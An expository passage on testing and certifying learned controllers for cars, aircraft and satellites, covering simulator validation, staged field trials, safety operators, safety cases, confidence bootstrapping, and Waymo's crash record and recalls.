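The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same software in it and in the field. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes one such test, which compared steering angle, sideways error and sideways acceleration in a driving simulator and on a real road. A simulator can agree well with reality on one measure and poorly on another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025), learned drone controllers settled on their targets without lasting error both in simulation and in real flight, but a measure that penalises slow correction was 35 to 60 per cent worse in flight. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 reported measurements for more than one of perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even when a simulator's images are convincing, there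 may therefore be no evidence that its cars brake as they do on the road.

Testers can also compare failure rates. In an invented example from the 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues set a tolerance of 2 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence:

1. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4 per cent.
2. It has 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, or 2.25 per cent. The confidence that the two rates agree within the tolerance is only 83 per cent, so the simulator fails.
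3. Doubling the simulated runs raises the confidence to 91 per cent, which is still too low.
4. The team improves the simulator and gets 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9 per cent. Confidence now exceeds 95 per cent and the simulator passes.

The team can then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate the simulated rate to within about 0.15 points. The real rate could still differ from it by much more, because the check allowed a gap of 2 points, which is large relative to a road rate of 3.4 per cent. The check is also nearly useless for deaths. A few hundred road runs will almost always contain none, so a simulator that could never produce a death would match them. Even if the simulated and road rates are equal, they can come from quite different failures.

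Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use simulation to improve a field estimate instead of replacing it. They simulate each real run and add many more simulated runs. If *F̄* is the average result in the field, *Ḡ* the average in the matching simulations and *Ḡ*′ the average in the additional ones, the corrected estimate is

*F̄* + *β*(*Ḡ*′ − *Ḡ*),

where *β* depends on how closely the simulated and real results move together. If the field runs happened to be easier than usual, the simulations show this and the formula corrects for it. A simulator whose results are always 20 per cent too high still works, because the method relies on correlation rather than equality.

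For a self-driving car at junctions, the correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9. With 781 additional simulations, 138 real runs gave as precise an estimate of the average closest distance to another vehicle as 807 real runs alone. For a four-legged robot trying to walk at a commanded speed, the correlation was 0.07, and simulation did not reduce the number of real runs needed. After the researchers trained a function to predict real results from simulated ones, the correlation rose to 0.62, and 145 real runs could match the precision of 200. These savings apply to estimates of averages. Luo and colleagues say that rare, severe outcomes need other methods.

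### Building up to a field trial

A field trial should begin where a failure would do the least harm, and then give the controller more authority or harder conditions. The table gives an illustrative plan for the braking car. The team has to write down the criteria beforehand, for the same reason it fixes a stopping rule in a reliability test.

| Stage | What happens | Advance if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
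| No authority | A human drives while the controller calculates commands that the car ignores | It would have braked for every hazard in the planned mileage | It would have driven into something |
| Closed course | The controller drives towards soft obstacles | It brakes in 300 varied approaches out of 300 | It fails in a way that simulation did not predict |
| Narrow conditions | It drives in one district, in dry daylight, at low speed | It completes the planned mileage within the permitted number of failures | There is a collision, or the operator or backup fails when needed |
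| Wider conditions | The team adds rain, darkness and higher speeds, one at a time | It meets the same criteria in each new condition | Any of the earlier reasons applies, or failures become more frequent |

The first stage puts nobody at extra risk from the controller. But, as with replaying a recording, the controller never has to deal with the results of its own late braking. The 300 approaches on the closed course support, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but only for the kinds of approach the team chose. After retraining, the car should go back at least to the closed course.

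Aircraft testers restrict conditions in a similar way. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a plan to fly a learned controller only in clear weather and within a fixed altitude range, with a safety pilot aboard. The aircraft would also use only part of its normal range of manoeuvres, so that the pilot could still recover it if the test crossed a limit.

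Changing one thing at a time also helps explain failures. In the first flights of the learned controller in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), the developers could not tell whether the small interceptor aircraft missed its targets because of the controller or the perception system. They then gave the controller the coordinates of a virtual target, so that it did not depend on perception, and flew six engagements against a stationary target and eight against a moving one. The controller could intercept virtual targets, and its flying resembled the simulation.

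One difference came from the training, in which simulated engagements ended at interception. The real aircraft flew through the virtual target and sometimes then turned violently to find it again. The team also suspected a poor estimate of the target's position in one flight but could not confirm it because they had not logged the estimate.

### Trials of learned controllers in the air and in orbit

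The X-62A, a modified F-16, has flown the best-known trials. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the US defence research agency DARPA, reports that learned controllers first flew the aircraft in December 2022, against simulated opponents. The flights differed somewhat from the simulations but produced no major problems. The team had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. Skipping it was reasonable only because the X-62A has a safety pilot and, according to its engineering contractor Calspan, can automatically disconnect the test software if it detects unsafe commands.

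In simulation, the controllers consistently beat human pilots. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team had to add one before live flights. Without that rule, a controller trained only to win could have damaged a real aircraft.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop (2024)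 dates the 21 flights to between December 2022 and September 2023, but Air & Space Forces Magazine places all of them before the dogfights.

The 21 flights tested several controllers from different developers, and the software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Even if they had all tested one unchanging controller, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that more than 87 per cent of such flights pass without a failure. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, says the safety system allows a team to update a controller and fly it again within hours. This helps development but leaves very little evidence about any one version. The Air Force has not released the results of the dogfights, and the programme's manager told Breaking Defense (2024) that asking who won would miss much of what the team had tested.

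Those controllers did not have to find their opponents with a real sensor. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that testers usually simulate sensor data at first because real data are noisy and incomplete, and they want to isolate one problem at a time. In April 2026, the X-62A used live infrared data to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. These show that the complete loop can work, but Lockheed Martin does not give the number of attempts, so we cannot calculate a success rate. A parallel programme tested rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by its users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

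*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) compared a learned controller with the existing one at Loon, a former Alphabet company that provided internet access from balloons. The balloons steered by rising or sinking into winds that blew in different directions. In a 39-day trial over the Pacific, the learned controller kept its balloons within 50 kilometres of their station 79 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the existing controller. Both controllers flew over the same region in the same weeks, so favourable winds were much less likely to explain the difference. However, the trial measured average performance on a task where drifting away is rarely dangerous, so it provides little evidence about rare, deadly failures.

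A small satellite cannot carry a safety pilot. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a controller entirely in simulation to turn InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, by changing the speed of its reaction wheels. During training, they varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent on each axis and increased the measured sensor noise by 20 per cent, so that the controller would tolerate errors in the model. But the satellite's own magnetic field was stronger than expected, and the team measured it in orbit and partly cancelled it.

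Soon after deployment and before the first test, the team tightened the limits on wheel speed and torque. A separate program would switch the controller off immediately if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second. On 30 October 2025, during a pass over the ground station, the controller reached its target to within one degree on every axis in 114 seconds and stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the recorded manoeuvre. It had not trained with the new torque limits, and the team then retrained it with them and loosened some for later tests. The pointing results come only from the satellite's gyroscopes, so they show how well it turned relative to its starting position, but not whether it pointed at the right part of the sky.

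### The safety operator as part of the test

A safety operator is a backup controller, so testers need to know how often the operator fails, as well as how often the automatic backup does. The operator has less time to act than the automatic backup. On the dry road described earlier, the automatic backup had to brake 23.75 metres from the obstacle when the car was travelling at 15 m/s. An operator who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 22.5 metres before the brakes engage and needs another 18.75 metres to stop, so they must start reacting when the obstacle is still 41.25 metres away.

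If a safety driver waits until the car is 23.75 metres from the obstacle to see whether it will brake by itself, the car hits the obstacle at about 52 km/h, barely slower than it was going. Always intervening at 41 metres prevents the crash, but then nobody learns whether the controller would have braked. Tests for late braking therefore belong on a closed course with a soft obstacle rather than on public roads.

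In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an other object, and discarded its record of her movement each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. When it identified an emergency, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to reduce needless stops. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever its own software was driving.

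The only backup was the operator, who had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before impact. The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and failing to guard against complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one. Uber designed the system expecting errors and relied on the operator to catch them, but had too little evidence that the operator would.

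Operators may become less reliable as the controller improves. Zhao and colleagues point out in a 2019 paper that drivers probably become less able to take over as the car improves, because they trust it more and pay less attention. A team can measure this by staging faults on a closed course, both at the start of a shift and late in it, and recording reaction times. Showing that an operator misses fewer than one fault in 100 takes about 300 staged faults without a miss. The team can then use cameras that detect when an operator looks away to check whether operators stay as attentive on the road.

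Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals. In the San Francisco area, it kept an employee in the driver's seat. Even if the software is the same, crash rates from the two services are not directly comparable because they test different combinations of car and human. In January 2026, Tesla began removing the employee from some Austin cars. This step towards driverless operation requires evidence about how the car performs on its own.

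A supervised crash rate doesn't by itself show how safe a controller would be without a supervisor. Suppose one controller makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its supervisor catches 98 per cent of them. Another makes one every 250,000 miles and its supervisor catches half. With supervisors, both crash once every 500,000 miles, but without them the first would crash 25 times as often as the second. To tell them apart, a developer has to record every intervention and work out what would have happened without it.

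### What disengagements can and cannot measure

A disengagement occurs when the safety operator or the system ends automated control. California requires companies that test self-driving cars there to report disengagements every year, which made disengagements per mile a popular measure of progress. It is a poor measure of safety because a cautious operator who takes over at every doubtful junction produces more disengagements than an inattentive one, and a company can reduce its count by choosing easier streets or telling operators to wait longer before taking over. The Uber operator's failure to take over in time would have kept the count low until the crash. Zhao and colleagues warn in the 2019 paper that using the rate as a safety indicator could be dangerous, partly because it encourages companies to improve the number instead of the car.

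Disengagements are common enough to forecast, however. The same paper fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's California data, which contained 528 disengagements. After each one, the models used the previous gaps to predict how far the cars would drive before the next. (The public data gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random within each month and checked whether this affected the results.)

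Of the eight available models, those shown in the paper disagreed, so the researchers compared past forecasts with what had happened. If a model is well calibrated, half of the actual distances between disengagements should be shorter than its median forecast. If 70 per cent are shorter, the model is too optimistic, and analysts can use its past errors to correct later forecasts. The correction removed most of the bias from most of the models and brought their predictions closer together. At the end of the data period, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

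If disengagements occurred at a constant rate, a median of 7,500 miles would mean about nine in the next 100,000 miles. A manager could use that figure to plan how many incidents staff will need to review, and investigate if 20 occurred instead. But the figure doesn't show how many of the nine would have ended in a crash. The human death rate used earlier is about one per 92 million miles, so even a very accurate forecast of disengagements barely tests the claim about deaths.

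## Releasing in stages and monitoring the fleet

After supervised trials, developers must decide whether to take the safety operator out of the car. The trials are rarely long enough to settle this by counting failures, so developers combine the road results with everything else they know about the car and release it in a way that limits the harm if they are wrong.

### The safety case and the rules

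A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for the UK's defence laboratory, in which arguments explain why the evidence supports each claim about the system. A claim like "The car is safe enough without a safety operator" is too vague for any test to support directly, so the writer breaks it into smaller claims. For the braking car, these might be that the controller detects obstacles often enough, the backup stops the car when the controller fails, and the car stays inside its operating domain.

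The writer also records reasons for doubt, called defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a trial in which the car hit a mattress. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false, such as the discovery that every mattress in the trials was white. Reviewers have to look for undercutting defeaters because a perfect test record does not reveal them.

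UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case for a self-driving car should cover, from hazards and machine learning to maintenance and the behaviour of other road users, and requires an independent assessment. It does not set a maximum failure rate or a required number of test miles, so two cars could both comply and still differ greatly in safety. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) points out that developers must keep updating a safety case under this standard with results from actual operation.

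California permits self-driving cars in steps. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and the state's utilities commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. At the federal level, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without government approval before release, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts mainly after release, through compulsory crash reports and recalls.

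The United Nations approach to automated driving, which many countries in Europe and Asia follow, requires more assessment before release. Authorities audit how the manufacturer manages safety, assess its safety case and test the vehicle. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles in service and report what it finds. An earlier UN regulation allowed automated lane-keeping on motorways in stages, first at speeds of up to 60 km/h and then, after an amendment, at up to 130 km/h.

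Bishop and colleagues explain that Western aviation regulators do not ask for statistical proof that software meets their one-in-a-billion target. The regulators accept compliance with a standard for good development practice instead, but much of that practice does not carry over to a learned controller. The European regulator therefore began its guidance on machine learning with systems that assist or work alongside a person, and left more autonomous ones for later. Britain's nuclear regulator expects evidence about the quality of development and evidence from independent checks that include statistical testing. This seems a better model for learned controllers, although the nuclear systems it applies to have much less extreme targets.

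### Letting each safe period justify a larger one

No developer can show before release that a car will be safe for its whole life. A regulator needs confidence only in the next stage of the release, such as 50 cars on the road for six months. If those cars have no accidents, the regulator has more evidence and can allow a larger fleet. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification in the same way. A new type of aircraft might make about 1,000 test flights, then 100 million or more flights over its lifetime. The test flights are little evidence that all of those later flights will be safe, but they can support confidence in the few aircraft that enter service in the first six months.

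Bishop and colleagues call this confidence bootstrapping and work out how fast a fleet may grow. Their calculation is a form of conservative Bayesian inference:

1. The assessor states a probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design fault at all.
2. The system completes *n* demands without a mishap. A demand might be one trip.
3. The assessor asks how likely it is to complete *m* more. If it has no fault, it certainly will. If it has one, it fails each demand with some unknown probability *q*.
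4. The method takes the value of *q* that gives the lowest answer:

confidence = minimum over *q* of [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ].

The worst *q* is an intermediate one, because a system that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails extremely rarely will probably get through the next period too. If *P* is 0.92 and the next period is five times the length of the past one, the worst case is a system that has a mishap, on average, about once in a period 2.7 times as long as the past one. Confidence that the next period will be free of mishaps is then still 95 per cent.

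The answer depends only on *P* and the ratio of future to past operation, so Bishop and colleagues can tabulate how much future operation a failure-free record supports.

| Starting confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Future operation supported at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 0.04 times past operation |
| 50 per cent | 0.2 times |
| 82 per cent | equal to past operation |
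| 90 per cent | 3 times |
| 92 per cent | 5 times |
| just under 95 per cent | 100 times |

The method is most useful to an assessor whose initial confidence is between 50 per cent and just below 95 per cent. At 50 per cent, the assessor can extend operation by only a fifth at a time. Just below 95 per cent, the assessor can extend it a hundredfold but has little need for the driving record.

A growing fleet uses up its permitted operation faster than a fixed one. Suppose five driverless trucks work in a mine for two years without a mishap, a total of 120 truck-months. With *P* at 0.92, this record supports another 600 truck-months, or ten years for the same five trucks. If the company instead adds ten trucks every month, the fleet will use up the 600 truck-months in about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the period covered by the record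 never falls below about 15 months. For a fleet that has added the same number of trucks every month from the start, the period covered is about 1.45 times the fleet's age, whatever that number is.

The method works for road cars only at the start. A mine truck might have a safety system simple enough to be free of faults, but Bishop and colleagues do not expect this of a car that relies on machine learning in city traffic. They suggest replacing "no fault" with "a very low accident rate", which gives nearly the same answer while the fleet is small. In their example, the assessor is 80 per cent confident that the accident rate is no more than one in 100 million kilometres and wants 90 per cent confidence in each next step. This allows each step to be up to three times the total operation so far. One car drives in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 car-months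 support another 39, which nine cars would complete in 4.3 months. The approximation holds for about 100 car-months.

A single mishap removes all of the guaranteed confidence. This is reasonable early on, because a car designed to have one serious accident per 100 million kilometres should not have one in its first 100,000. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is safe, and its developer then has to estimate their rate.

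### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has by far the longest public record of driving without a human in the driver's seat. It opened its driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles. They were in 95 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places (about 3 crashes instead of 58). They were also in 82 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury, and 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle.

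The 58 is an estimate, and its accuracy matters as much as the count of 3. Waymo starts with crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates, and keeps only those involving passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose that human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is 3 crashes per million miles. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving in the centre, the fair benchmark for them is 5. Waymo applies this adjustment to all its benchmarks, using the distribution of its own miles.

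Only the any-injury benchmark is corrected for unreported crashes. According to a federal estimate, people fail to report 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, whereas a robotaxi company must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. Dividing the police figure by 0.68 allows for this. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Leaving the serious-injury and airbag benchmarks uncorrected probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

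Comparisons of robotaxis with human drivers must also count the same thing on both sides. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the human rate of 1.9 crashes makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

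The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. After removing duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, they had 736 crashes from all companies and judged 22 per cent of them reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower.

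Both analyses find that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers overall, but their figures differ. In San Francisco, Waymo calculates a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes, while the IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 35 per cent fewer reportable crashes. The two figures cover different outcomes and years, and the IIHS compared Waymo with the whole urban area without adjusting for where the cars drove within it. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. The overall result is convincing, but anyone quoting a figure for a single city should say which benchmark it uses.

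### What three crashes can support

With only three crashes observed, the true rate could be considerably different. The exact 95 per cent interval for a Poisson count, the standard model for rare independent events, runs from 0.6 to 8.8 when the observed count is 3. Against 58 expected crashes, this is a reduction of between 85 and 99 per cent. Waymo also sets a crash aside as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the police report in time, so some serious crashes may be missing from the count. If there were three more, the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

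Waymo has driven too few miles to support a conclusion about its death rate. At the national rate used earlier, which is only a rough guide because it includes freeways and country roads, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that Waymo's death rate is no higher. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles, and it does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the reports up to 2024, but a fleet of average human drivers would have had a better than even chance of the same result over 50 million miles.

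Waymo also studied deaths by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and putting its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software avoids some common human mistakes, such as speeding, but these simulations cannot measure how often it would cause fatal crashes of a kind that people do not.

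The record also combines every software version since 2020. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, so a release that lasts four weeks covers about 15 million. At the average rate so far, the expected number of serious-injury crashes for that release would be 0.17. For a release ten times as dangerous, it would be 1.7, and there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing none. Serious-crash counts can therefore show that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers over several years, but they are nearly useless for checking a single release.

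### Objections to the comparison

Many robotaxis are empty when they crash, so fewer people can be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found nobody inside in 52 per cent of driverless crashes. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28 per cent of those involving driverless cars and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied robotaxis raises the 28 per cent to 44, which removes about 42 per cent of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag figures show the same 82 per cent reduction, which supports this reply. As a rough check, applying Jang's ratio to Waymo's injury rate would lower the reduction in injury crashes from 82 per cent to about 72, so empty cars explain some of the advantage but far from all of it.

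Others object that human drivers are a poor standard, as in Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. Waymo answers that its statistics measure the effect of adding its cars to existing traffic. A comparison with sober drivers would require data on how many miles sober people drive, which nobody records. Insurance data offer a partial test. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. But Waymo had only two such claims, and the comparison still includes impaired drivers.

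Operators also write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang used a language model to read the descriptions of 26 crashes where the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, and the model identified this in only 7. Researchers should therefore rely on physical details, such as which part of each car was hit, wherever the reports record them. Even these details can mislead. Counting tows, for example, overstates how severe robotaxi crashes are, because companies tow any robotaxi that cannot continue by itself, however slight the damage.

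Some differences are harder to remove. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of its cities gets much snow. The record covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison.

### Failures that the crash record does not show

A crash rate will not reveal dangerous behavior that a car repeats without yet hitting anyone, as happened with school buses. Jonathan Adkins, who leads an association of state highway safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these cars by data from millions of miles rather than by one viral video, which is right for the overall crash rate.

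American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that sometimes made its cars stop for a bus and then drive on too early. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, which included school buses. The software could therefore classify a car waiting behind or beside a bus as being in the way and move it off. The rules for stopping and for keeping clear were each reasonable, but together they produced an illegal manoeuvre without any part failing.

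Waymo received 12 citations in less than two months. A video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo finished installing new software on all affected cars on 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. A software recall puts the defect and its remedy on the public record without requiring anyone to return a car. Waymo said it knew of no collisions caused by the fault.

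The violations continued, and the Austin school district documented 19 in all, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a car that had stopped for a bus drove on after a remote employee wrongly confirmed that no children were present. Retraining the controller would not prevent that error, so a test of the fix has to include the people who advise the car.

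In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's response that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber crash, is also looking into the school-bus violations.

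The later violations show that the November update did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The faulty software had been on the road for only three months before the fix, while the investigation continued for almost a year afterwards, as the fleet grew quickly. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA has not published its total count. Nobody has published how many stopped buses the cars met, either. Without both numbers, we cannot tell whether the rate per encounter fell. Waymo's reply does not settle this either, because a citation requires a witness or a camera, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

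On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the company tightened its weather restrictions and changed its maps the same day, then recalled 3,791 vehicles. It was right to start by, in effect, narrowing the operating domain while it worked on the software. In its filing, Waymo estimated that all of the vehicles had the defect. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so they can all fail in the same way on the same day, unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes. Head Topics reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stalled at dark traffic lights and delayed an emergency vehicle by 40 minutes, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

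Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes. Head Topics counts at least 13 entries into construction zones in five weeks, starting in Phoenix in April 2026. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that Waymo then filed a recall but was still working on the remedy, and that it knew of no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents. Waymo filed a second recall, for intersections where an officer directs traffic, after a collision. It had already updated the software for that recall.

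The 95 per cent figure can be accurate despite these failures, but it does not excuse them. The freeway failures happened on roads that the crash comparison excludes. The school-bus violations caused no reported collision, so even a perfect crash record would omit them. A regulator needs both the overall rate and separate tests of specific situations where a rare mistake could kill.

### Testing whether a fix works

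Suppose a developer claims that, after an update, its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation, by the 3/*p* rule. If one violation occurs, about 4,700 encounters are needed.

A large fleet can collect these quickly. If each of 3,000 cars meets a stopped bus once a fortnight, the fleet needs two weeks of term time. But if the update has failed and the cars still pass one bus in 100, those two weeks will contain about 30 violations, each with children nearby. It is safer to stage the test:

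1. Replay the known violations in simulation with the new software, and vary the position of the bus, the traffic and the delay before the bus moves.
2. Drive at a real bus on a closed course, with dummies instead of children.
3. Complete 300 encounters on the road with safety operators. An update that still fails once in 100 has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once here.
4. Release it to part of the fleet, keep the other cars away from school buses, and continue to 3,000.

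The developer needs a count of school-bus encounters that doesn't rely on the cars' own logs, for example from cameras on the buses. A car that mistakes a school bus for a lorry will not log the encounter, so its records leave out the cases where it is most likely to break the law. The encounters must also vary, since 3,000 at the same 40 bus stops would be far from independent. The developer should check whether the fix has caused new problems, such as cars waiting behind parked buses with no lights flashing.

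### How much old evidence survives a software change

Strictly, the count of safe miles restarts with every release, but restarting it discards years of relevant driving data. Insurers face the same problem when they price liability. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each release as a sudden change in the risk an insurer covers, and notes that data for any one version in any one city are sparse. Even with 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, Jang's model gave a city's own record a weight of only 12 to 46 per cent, with the remaining weight on data from the other cities.

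According to Bishop and colleagues, if the developer can show that an update does not reduce safety, miles driven by the old version can count as miles for the new one, and any error will be on the cautious side. In practice, developers can only be fairly confident that an update is no less safe. Suppose the old version's record is so long that nobody doubts it met the target, and an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse. The old record then guarantees only 90 per cent confidence that the new version meets the target. Developers can raise that figure by driving the new version, but not by adding more miles with the old one.

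*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old evidence counts in a similar case, where the software stays the same but the season changes from winter to summer. In the paper's example, an assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in at most one of 10,000 driving scenarios, and 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. For this purpose, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide about as much evidence as 120 such scenarios in summer. The paper leaves software changes to future work. Miles driven before retraining may count for even less, because it is harder to compare the behaviour of two networks than the weather in two seasons.

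The best evidence before release that a new version is no worse probably comes from the side-by-side stress tests described earlier, which look for cases where only the new version fails. The developer's history also matters. If 3 of the last 20 updates made some important behaviour worse, it is hard to defend 99 per cent confidence that the next one will not. Bloomfield and colleagues add claims about the process, including that the company made the agreed change correctly and sent it to the right vehicles.

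Repairs do not necessarily keep lowering the failure rate either. If developers removed each fault after it caused an accident or near miss, the total number of accidents over a fleet's life would have a limit. But Bishop and colleagues warn that, with machine learning, the failure rate may just go up and down.

### Which early warnings to track

Safety analysts distinguish lagging indicators, such as injuries, from leading indicators, which should change before anyone is hurt. Leading indicators provide much more data, but a developer has to show that they are related to accidents. The table gives a reasonable set of indicators for the braking car.

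| Warning | Count it per | A rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic violations, by type | occasion on which the rule applied | a fault that has not yet caused a crash |
| Takeovers by the backup | 1,000 miles | a worse controller, or harder conditions |
| Obstacles the monitor missed | obstacle that required braking | a monitor and controller that fail together |
| Unfamiliar-input alarms | hour, by place and weather | cars operating outside the training data |
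| Wrong answers from remote staff | request for help | poor training, or unclear questions from the car |
| Hard braking and being hit from behind | 1,000 miles | needless stops |

Detailed logs like those Salako and Muhammad describe also let the developer tell whether a rise came from the new release or from the rain. The developer should set the alarm levels before the release.

Minor injuries can already serve as a warning for a fleet as large as Waymo's. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it should have about 10 in 15 million miles, which it drives in just under four weeks. If the company investigates whenever that period has 16 or more, it will have a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time and an 84 per cent chance of noticing a release that doubles the rate. A doubling of serious-injury crashes, from an expected 0.17 to 0.33 over the same period, would not be detectable.

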